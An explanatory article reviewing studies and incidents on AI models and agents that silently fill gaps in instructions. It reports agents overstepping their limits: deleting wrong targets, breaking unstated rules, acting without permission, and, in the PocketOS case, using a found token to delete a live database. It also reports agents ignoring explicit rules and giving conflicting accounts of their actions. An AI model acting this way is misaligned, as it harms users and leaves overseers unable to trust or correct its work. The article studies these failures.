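In Cahyono's test, most of the incomplete answers didn't indicate that anything was missing. Models usually don't mention the details they add, either. Suppose an agent told to "book a reasonable flight" takes one for $390 and reports only that the booking is complete. It may not have detected that the budget was missing, or it may have noticed, settled on a limit of $400 and left this out of its report. It could instead have given a false report, such as that the traveller had asked for a flight under $400.

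The traveller cannot tell whether the model missed a gap in the instructions or noticed it and did not say so, but the two problems need different remedies. A model that misses gaps has to get better at finding them, whereas one that notices them without reporting them may only need different instructions or training.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) suggests that training models to reason at length may favour internal thinking over interaction with the user. It presents nine examples from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose working is visible. When a maths problem did not specify what to calculate, R1 made up a goal in the first paragraph of its reasoning and then solved for it. When a problem lacked a premise, R1 noted in its reasoning that something was missing, but tried to fill the gap itself instead of asking. Because the paper chose these examples, they do not show how often R1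 does either.

### Recognising ambiguity but answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had ten models answer 1,000 questions and, in a separate test, judge whether each one was ambiguous. They sampled the questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that human annotators have marked as clear or ambiguous. The 575 ambiguous questions averaged more than four readings each. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

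When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of them, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given retrieved text |
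|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The third column makes the models' recognition of ambiguity look much less impressive. GPT-4o also judged most of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B's judgments were almost unrelated to which questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged about 65% of the questions that had been rewritten to spell out a single reading. So models recognise ambiguity more often than they ask about it partly because they readily answer "ambiguous" when the prompt raises the possibility. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have questioned most of the people who had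 been clear.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were better at telling the two kinds apart, but they also rarely asked questions. They seem to recognize the difference to some extent but not act on it. However, the test instructions were to answer the question directly, which probably discouraged the models from asking any of their own.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages generally made answers more accurate, but eight of the ten models asked about ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two did not change. Six models also became worse at recognising ambiguity, with GPT-4o's recognition rate falling from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a supporting passage as a cue that the question is answerable. A chatbot that searches first and finds a page about the 1982 film may therefore be less likely to ask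 which Annie the user meant.

All ten models are old, and the newest, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. The exact rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

### Wrong about what is missing

A model can also notice that something is missing but misidentify what it is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests this with Prolog, a programming language in which a computer tries to prove a query from a list of facts and rules. In some tests, the researchers left out a fact that the proof needed, so the right response was to reject the query.

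On long proofs, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of these queries, but only 34 of its explanations named the missing fact. Another 21 wrongly named facts that the model could have proved, and the remaining 29 were vague or gave no reasoning. In another set of 91 correct rejections, only 11% of the explanations named the right fact. The researchers conclude that the stated reasoning does not faithfully reflect how the query is derived. They had only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, because OpenAI keeps the full version private, and they used a language model to analyse that summary.

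These are logic problems, so the percentages may not carry over to everyday requests. But a user who relied on such an explanation would look for the wrong piece of information. Su and Cardie found a milder mismatch in the reasons models gave for ambiguity. The models attributed it to a name shared by several people or things more often than people did, and less often noticed that a question left its scope open. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent or the site of a single battle.

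### How training may favour a direct answer

Su and Cardie argue that training teaches models to hide their doubts, because people reward answers that look helpful. They did not train any models to test this. Herlihy and colleagues set out the argument most fully. Because raters in preference training usually compare single replies, the model learns to maximise the expected value of

U(θ, q, a)

where θ is what the user wants, q is the request, a is the reply and U measures how useful the reply is. But the user cares about the result of the whole conversation, which is

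U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, …)

where o₁ is the user's response to the first reply and a₂ is the model's second reply. A clarifying question contributes almost nothing to the first quantity, because its benefit arrives with a₂.

If, as before, 60% of people who ask a model to "send the report to the team" want an email and 40% want a chat message, sending an email immediately satisfies 60% of them. Asking which they prefer might satisfy 95%, which is still much better even if the interruption is as bad as failing another 5%. But a rater who compares the two replies sees a finished email next to a question that has produced nothing so far. A rater who wanted an email anyway is even more likely to choose the email.

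Raters have to guess what the user wanted, and their own tastes may differ from the user's. Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that raters may prefer longer and more detailed replies than users do.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for the effect of preference training in what models write. They took conversations between people in teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had models write the expert's next message at each point. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see", which are three ways of checking or showing understanding. Messages from GPT-3.5 were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these.

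Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training erodes this behaviour, but their figures for clarifying questions offer little support for this. In the emotional support conversations, a version of the open model Mistral trained only on example responses asked a clarifying question in 0.47% of its messages. After preference training, it asked one in 0.93%, a difference well within the margin of error. The human supporters asked one in about 3%. Mistral's follow-up questions did fall from 20.0% to 16.0%, so preference training may discourage some kinds of question, but this model hardly ever asked for clarification even before it.

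The way reasoning models are trained also encourages them to answer directly. Developers train them largely on problems with a checkable final answer and reward correct answers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that these problems contain all the information needed, while real requests often do not. A model trained only on complete problems never encounters one where it should ask for more information. The paper's remedy is to add 120,000 problems with a missing premise and reward the model for asking about it, giving a conditional answer or declining to answer. If a problem leaves out a ticket price, for example, a conditional answer could be "three times the price of one ticket".

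### Scoring what happens next

If short-sighted ratings are the cause, scoring replies by how the conversation turns out should change what models do. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) tried this with three small open models in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. For each search query, a model wrote six possible clarifying questions. Simulated users who meant different things by the query replied to each question, and a model then answered every user. A question scored well if many of the users got the answer they had in mind. They then trained the models to prefer higher-scoring questions.

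For comparison, they ranked the same candidate questions with a standard reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 for how well the final answers match the ones users expected.

| Base model | Trained only on example questions | Then on ratings of single replies | Then on results of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
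| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Only the scoring differs between the last two columns, so comparing them is fair. The comparison shows that ratings of single replies are a poor way to identify useful questions. But every model in the table asked a question every time, so the comparison does not show whether such ratings make a model stop asking.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Scoring by the outcome raised the share of queries on which the Llama 2 model asked from 12% to 56%, and raised the share for the other two models from about 40% to about 60%. The training did much less to improve the models' judgment. Llama 2's choices matched the human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. The model was better at recognising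 when its direct answer would be correct.

Later experiments extended the idea to longer conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates the rest of the conversation to estimate how much each reply contributes in the long run. In a study with 201 people, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for the timing and content of its questions, and reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) penalises a model for being slow to detect a missing premise, which improved detection and task success.

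*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports one of the largest changes. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description, so asking a question raised the reward only if it improved that description.

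When the number of questions was fixed, training raised Qwen3-8B's share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so training had made the model better at asking questions, not at guessing. When it was free to choose whether to ask, the untrained model rarely did. The trained model asked more but often stopped before it had found all the details.

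Seventy-six people then used both versions to recreate a photograph. With the trained model, they got closer matches while answering 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9. Each round was also about a minute and a half shorter, even though the questions were longer. Both versions kept asking until the person stopped, so the result reflects the quality of the questions. The participants could also see the photograph, whereas a real user may not have decided what they want.

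Together, these experiments show that training can make models ask more often and ask better questions. They don't prove that single-reply ratings were the reason models didn't ask before, since training could teach a model to ask whatever the reason was.

### What one sentence of instruction can change

If models stay silent about their guesses mainly by default, a plain instruction should be enough to change that. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this in a small pilot in November 2026. In one of the five scenarios, a student asks an admissions assistant whether their overseas degree qualifies, what English test score they need and whether a 70% average is enough. The assistant's reference material may cover only one or two of these questions. A good answer uses the material where it can and does not make up the rest.

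It was sometimes easy to draw a wrong inference from the material. In a scenario about UK immigration, the material stated that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement. It did not specify what the surcharge pays for, but a reader could easily conclude that healthcare would be free for the whole family.

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B, collecting five answers per case. He then added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model to answer only from the material and to point out anything the material did not cover.

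| Share of question parts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude, with the sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered, but the model made a claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered, but the model added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered, but the model did not answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Mohammadi concludes that the high figures do not reflect "an inability to hold back", which seems right for this task. Without the extra sentence, the models had no instruction to rely only on the material, and many users would want an assistant to add what it knows. But the reader could not tell which parts came from the material.

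However, the pilot measured whether models avoided unsupported claims, not whether they told the user about the gap. An answer that skipped the part the reference text didn't cover still counted as correct. The gap was also in the reference text, which the model could check, rather than in the user's request.

Even with the instruction, a model could still state a claim more firmly than its source did. For example, the material might say that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model would answer the user's question about them with an unqualified "no". A user who knows the assistant is working from reference material will probably assume that the "no" comes from the material. These cases were hard to score. When Mohammadi used a stronger model as the judge, the measured rate of added claims under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama. Only the large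 differences in the table are reliable, because there were 30 cases and one author both wrote the questions and checked the judge.

Other attempts to change the default with instructions have had mixed results. Herlihy and colleagues found that a simple prompt made GPT-4 ask for clarification more often when a request was underspecified. A prompt from Shaikh and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but its rate of clarifying questions reached only about 1%. An instruction seems to work best when it specifies exactly what to do and the model can check the text it was given for the missing detail.

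### How an early guess persists

A guess that the model does not mention can also affect the rest of the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and only later mentions the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received everything at once.

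The models often produced a full solution before they had the information for it, filling the gaps with assumptions. On coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of problem they answered early.

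A further test gives better evidence that the early attempts do harm. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same information in several ways on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
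| One piece per message, then a full list at the end | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message restated every piece and said that the model's earlier solutions were wrong, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list at the start. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts.

Those attempts matter because each new token depends on all the earlier text, including the model's own replies. If the model has written a program that sorts a list from low to high, that sort order is part of the text, and nothing marks it as a guess. When the user adds a requirement, the model tends to patch the old program instead of reconsidering it. Laban and colleagues found that solutions grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

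Reminding the model that it could ask did little to prevent this. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's prompt warning that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose by about one point. Unlike Mohammadi's instruction, this sentence did not tell the model what to do about a gap, and the model had no reference text to check against.

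The simulated users rarely corrected a wrong assumption, but a real person might if they noticed it. The models are also old, though GPT-5.2 showed a similar drop in the test by Liu and colleagues. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then paste that list into a new conversation. This keeps the user's requirements and removes the model's guesses, as long as the model hasn't included any guesses in the list.

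### People also act on guesses

People do not always ask for clarification either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations between pairs of people building structures in the video game Minecraft. In each pair, an architect who could see the target structure but not touch the blocks gave instructions to a builder, who placed them.

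The builders almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. In one conversation, the architect said "the previous one", which could have meant two things, and the builder picked one. The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it and asked "like that?" Builders often checked in this way after acting, which none of the models did. The builders also asked beforehand about details the architect had left out entirely, such as the colour of the blocks or which way they should face.

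The models asked about ambiguous phrases more often than people did. Of 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene, the human builders asked about none and Llama 3.3 70B asked about five. However, the models' instructions required them to ask whenever something was unclear, and the human builders had no such rule. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether the questions would have helped. In many cases they would have been pointless, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without specifying which part.

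Guessing carried little risk for the builders, because the architect could see each block being placed and the builder could easily move it. Still, it sometimes wasted effort. One builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and then had to redo a large part of the structure. At the same point in the conversation, a model asked whether to mirror the blocks.

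## What goes wrong when an agent acts on an unflagged guess?

Unlike the architect in the Minecraft study, someone who leaves an agent to work on a company's servers may see only a message that the job is finished. If the agent guessed wrong about which database to clear or which files it could open, the person may not find out until the mistake is hard to undo.

### Deleting "the old one"

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that covers 69 routine tasks in running software, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or deleting old branches. Each task draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

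For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and made 31 other versions by swapping phrases. The versions cover every combination of how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether they place the task on a contained system or on a shared or live one (two levels). There are 2,208 instructions in total. The files, tools and correct action stay the same within each task, so differences in results between versions come from the wording.

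A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Suppose a project has three branches that nobody has touched for months. The main version already includes everything in "login-fix", a colleague hasn't finished "payments", and some customers still rely on "release-1". The instruction "Delete login-fix" specifies both the action and the branch. "Tidy up login-fix" is vaguer about the action, but an agent can inspect the branch, see that nobody needs it any more, and reasonably conclude that tidying up means deleting it. "Delete the old one" is clear about the action but could refer to any of the three branches.

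An agent might sort the branches by date and delete "payments" because it is the oldest, which UnderSpecBench would count as a wrong target. Or the agent might delete every branch older than 90 days, which would remove "login-fix", as the person wanted, but also the other two. A test that checked only whether "login-fix" was gone would count this as a success. UnderSpecBench uses a script to compare the system before and after each run. A run is a safe success only if the agent took the intended action, left everything else alone and used a command no broader than necessary.

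Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4) and three harnesses (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex). They turned off approval prompts, so no human could stop a command before it ran.

Agents hit a wrong target or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs, but its introduction and detailed results show that this range excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

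Which system looks worst depends on whether overstepping is measured across all runs or only across runs where the system acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate across all runs because it acted in 83% of them. When it acted, it overstepped about 56% of the time, close to the lowest rate of the five systems. Codex-5.1-mini in the Codex harness acted in only about 48% of its runs but overstepped in 67.8% of those. Neither measure gives the rate for everyday requests, because only a quarter of the instructions fully identified the target.

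### Why a missing target does the most damage

The table compares the two ends of each scale, combining all five systems. The last three columns are percentages of the runs in which an agent acted. "Wrong target" and "went too far" overlap, since deleting a colleague's branch can count as both.

| What varied | Version | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
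| Action | Clearest | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action | Vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Target | Clearest | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target | Vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Reach | Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Reach | Shared or live system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Each row averages over the other two kinds of change. Agents hit the wrong target in 31.9% of their actions even when the requested action was clearest, largely because most of those instructions still had an unclear target.

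Instructions did some damage when they were vague about the action and far more when they were vague about the target. An agent can often infer a vague action from a named target, as with "Tidy up login-fix", but the word "delete" doesn't indicate what to delete, and the command won't run until the agent supplies a target. Ji and colleagues report that, in the logs, agents picked a plausible target from their surroundings and acted on it without confirming the choice.

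When the instruction placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would affect other people, agents were only slightly less likely to act. A careful engineer would probably hesitate more there. This comparison had only two levels, so it was a weaker test than the other two, but the difference was small for all five systems.

The agents did ask more questions as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about, because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the person meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of its runs in one harness and 44.5% in the other, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. The researchers suspect that the Codex harness makes it easier to ask the user a question.

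Mistakes also spread further in some parts of a system than in others. Agents went too far in 14.4% of all runs on tasks such as managing a list of issues, where the correct action changes one item. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Those tasks often involve settings that affect many things. For example, an agent trying to silence one alert may edit rules that also control others.

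Most of the models in the study were small, and stronger ones may guess better. The test environments also lacked the notes and colleagues that might reveal which branch someone meant. But an agent in a real company would face many more possible branches than a small test project contains.

### Work that looks finished

If an agent removes the wrong thing, the person may notice that the thing they wanted gone is still there. Breaking an unstated rule can be harder to notice, because the agent can still deliver exactly what the person asked for. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by scoring the result separately from how the agent achieved it.

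Their benchmark, from October, adapts 48 tasks from two earlier collections. The tasks include setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio and writing a report from access logs. Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing. The constraints are rules about which actions the agent may take, which data it may open and what it has to preserve. The researchers ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, both from 2026.

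A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent followed the rules in the full instructions, including any the researchers had removed from the version it received.

| What the instructions left unclear | Completed | Complied with the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
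| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average, unclear constraints, whether vague or missing, lowered completion by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0 points. Agents complied in almost half of the runs with vague constraints but in fewer than one in 20 with missing ones. When constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule.

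When someone forgets to state the goal, the agent usually fails to deliver what they wanted, so they will probably notice that something is wrong. A forgotten rule is harder to notice because the agent can break it and still finish the work. In the permissions task, the agent can open a credentials file that was off limits and still give the folder the right settings. The person would have to read the log of the agent's actions to find out that it had opened the file.

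The agents' own questions would not have helped much. Nobody answered questions during the test, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have changed:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The formula therefore uses the actual result, J, when the agent did not ask. When it did ask, the formula uses F, on the assumption that the agent would have done as well as with full instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints, perhaps because they could keep working without them but not without a goal.

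### Harm without blame

The missing-constraint test fails agents for breaking a rule that nobody gave them, which seems unfair. An agent could pass only by inferring the rule or by happening to avoid the forbidden actions. The researchers had also supplied tools that could reach protected information, so the forbidden actions were easy to take. The 0% success rate is therefore a poor measure of the agents' judgment.

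It is still a reasonable measure of what happens to the user. If an agent copies a customer's password into a shared report, the customer has to change the password whether or not anyone told the agent to leave it out. A user deciding whether to rely on the result needs to know how often this happens, even if a reasonable stranger might have done the same.

How much blame an agent and its developers deserve depends on what the agent could have inferred. It can't know that a company has privately agreed to stop using one of its two sales databases. But most people would expect it to leave a credentials file closed if the task didn't require opening it, or to look for a backup before deleting files, as the phone agents in *Implicit Intelligence* could have done. AM-Bench's constraints cover access, approval and preservation, so the 4.7% figure probably includes both rules an agent could have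 inferred and rules it couldn't.

The tests with vague constraints are fairer because the agent has a clue that something is unclear. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described tools for reading people's profiles as resources for the work. An agent could notice the tension and ask whether the profiles were allowed. The objection is also weaker for UnderSpecBench, where an agent that has just listed three old branches can see that "the old one" could mean any of them.

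Users may be able to prevent the harm even when the agent is not to blame. Huang and colleagues advise them to state first which actions and data are permitted, because agents rarely ask. This works only for rules the user thinks of, and people who know a workplace well may not realise that a rule needs stating.

### Unstated limits and ignored instructions

An agent can also overstep without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. She has lost nothing of value, because these were promotions and other unimportant mail, but she had asked only for advice and the agent made the decision for her.

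The researchers built a benchmark of 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. For each task, they listed actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with code that will not compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's code in a public reply. The user did not prohibit posting, but permission to read a forum does not normally include permission to publish under someone else's name.

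Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its authority. Overall, the rate also differed little between low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

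In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents also overstepped about as often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. A test that counted only harmful actions would have missed more than a third of the oversteps.

Not all of these cases involve an agent filling a gap. In 118 of the 286 tasks, the agent came across malicious text, such as a planted command or a forged approval. But in matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they met malicious text (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included vague limits and ambiguous phrases, but also others, such as an approved procedure that took longer than a shortcut. The results do not separate these pressures, so it is unclear how often vague wording alone was responsible.

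It can be hard to tell whether an agent has gone beyond a request. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send the user's performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human reviewer considered this outside the request, but the language model that judged the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs the human checked.

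Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The questions may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway. In 68.4% of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent asked nothing until after its first overstep, when the user could only object to what it had already done.

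An agent that ignores an explicit instruction fails differently from one that acts on a guess, because the user did state the limit. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) separate the two failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study of user complaints. They collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. The model identified 4,367 such posts, which described 6,623 failures of 23 types.

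| Type of failure | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |

These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often each failure happens. They probably understate the last two rows relative to the first. A user who wrote "don't touch the tests" can point to the broken instruction, but a user who never mentioned the tests may not realise that the agent changed them. Over the 18 months, the broader group that includes ignored instructions fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but complaints about agents that ran on without making progress or used too many resources grew over the same period, which would also have reduced the share.

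A more detailed request can help prevent these failures when the agent would have respected the limit if it had known about it, but does much less when the agent disregards limits it already knows about.

### The PocketOS database

A widely reported case from 2026 may have involved both problems. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, an AI agent deleted the company's live database with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers use them.

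The agent ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held live data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, as Abdelwahab confirms on behalf of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent chose the method itself and assumed how far the command would reach. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", according to the AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The agent was therefore missing a fact about the system, what the volume contained, and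 it wrote that it had not checked.

Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of underspecification, because the instruction did not enforce the limit to the staging environment. But Crane said the project had explicit safety rules, Information Age reports, and the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it had. If that is accurate, the agent also ignored instructions, and a clearer request might not have saved the database.

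Railway's design turned the wrong guess into an emergency. The token gave access to everything in the account, although the agent's task needed much less. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately. Abdelwahab writes that the 48-hour delay now applies to that interface too. Crane considered Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the access by itself.

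At first, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the newer data. Some articles published before the recovery describe the loss as permanent.

None of these accounts quotes the task PocketOS gave the agent or the full text of the agent's rules, so it is hard to tell how much the instructions left out and how much the agent ignored. The agent's "confession" does not settle this, because the model wrote it afterward in reply to a demand for an explanation, and it may be a plausible story that fits the outcome. Live Science similarly notes that such systems produce text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. The deletion itself is much better established, since Railway published the command.

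### Seventy-two eggs

The evidence is thinner for a grocery order that made the news in November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that Matt Smith gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list. The delivery included four cartons of 18 eggs, although eggs were not on the list.

When Smith asked why, the agent replied that it could find no note explaining the choice of four cartons. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs. After Smith pointed out that there was no such line, it said it had added the eggs for no reason.

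Smith's request may not have left anything out. Shopping lists often omit brands and quantities, which a helper has to choose, but a helper isn't usually expected to add products. The eggs and the number of cartons still count as filled-in details because the agent supplied both. It may have misread the photo, drawn on an earlier order or simply made an error. Its two explanations conflict, so they don't help determine which of these happened.

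The story rests on a screenshot that Smith posted, and Landymore does not name the agent. In the screenshot, the agent refers to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith completed the purchase himself and could have seen the eggs before paying. The guess may therefore not have been fully silent. But a long cart does not show which items the agent added and which the person asked for.

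### The failures people expect to miss

Smith found out about the mistake because 72 eggs arrived at his house. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents to see whether people expect to notice other failures. Each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure from the Reddit study, then rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

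People tended to rate the more severe types as harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and zero would mean no relationship. Bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking and giving a false account of completed work were all rated severe and hard to notice. Asking for unnecessary permission and stopping too early were rated among the least severe, and a user would normally notice either one immediately.

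The participants judged written scenarios, and the researchers did not test whether they would catch failures in their own work. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. People who reported experiencing a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. This is partly to be expected, because people can only report failures they discovered. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of private information reported experiencing it. Such exposure may be rare, or some of the others may never have found out.

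## When should a system ask instead of assuming?

Whether a system should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble the question would cause. Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs, would probably have preferred to answer a question about them first. But a shopping agent that asked about every brand and quantity on his list would save him little effort.

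### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose an agent has to fill in one missing detail. Let p be the probability that its guess is right and L the loss if a wrong guess stands. A question takes the person effort c to answer, and a stated assumption takes effort s to read. If the agent states a wrong assumption, the person catches it with probability d and then spends effort r repairing the damage.

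| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Silent completion | (1 − p)L |
| Stated assumption | s + (1 − p)[(1 − d)L + dr] |
| Clarifying question | c |

With the invented values p = 0.9, L = 100, d = 0.6, r = 10, s = 1 and c = 5, the expected loss from staying silent is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The expected loss from stating the assumption is 1 + 0.1 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) = 5.6. Asking has an expected loss of 5, slightly less than stating the assumption and half that of staying silent.

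The ranking is sensitive to p, the chance that the guess is right. With the other numbers fixed, asking ranks first when p is below about 91.3%, stating the assumption ranks first between 91.3% and 98.1%, and guessing without saying so ranks first above that. An agent would have to know its own accuracy to within a few percentage points to choose correctly.

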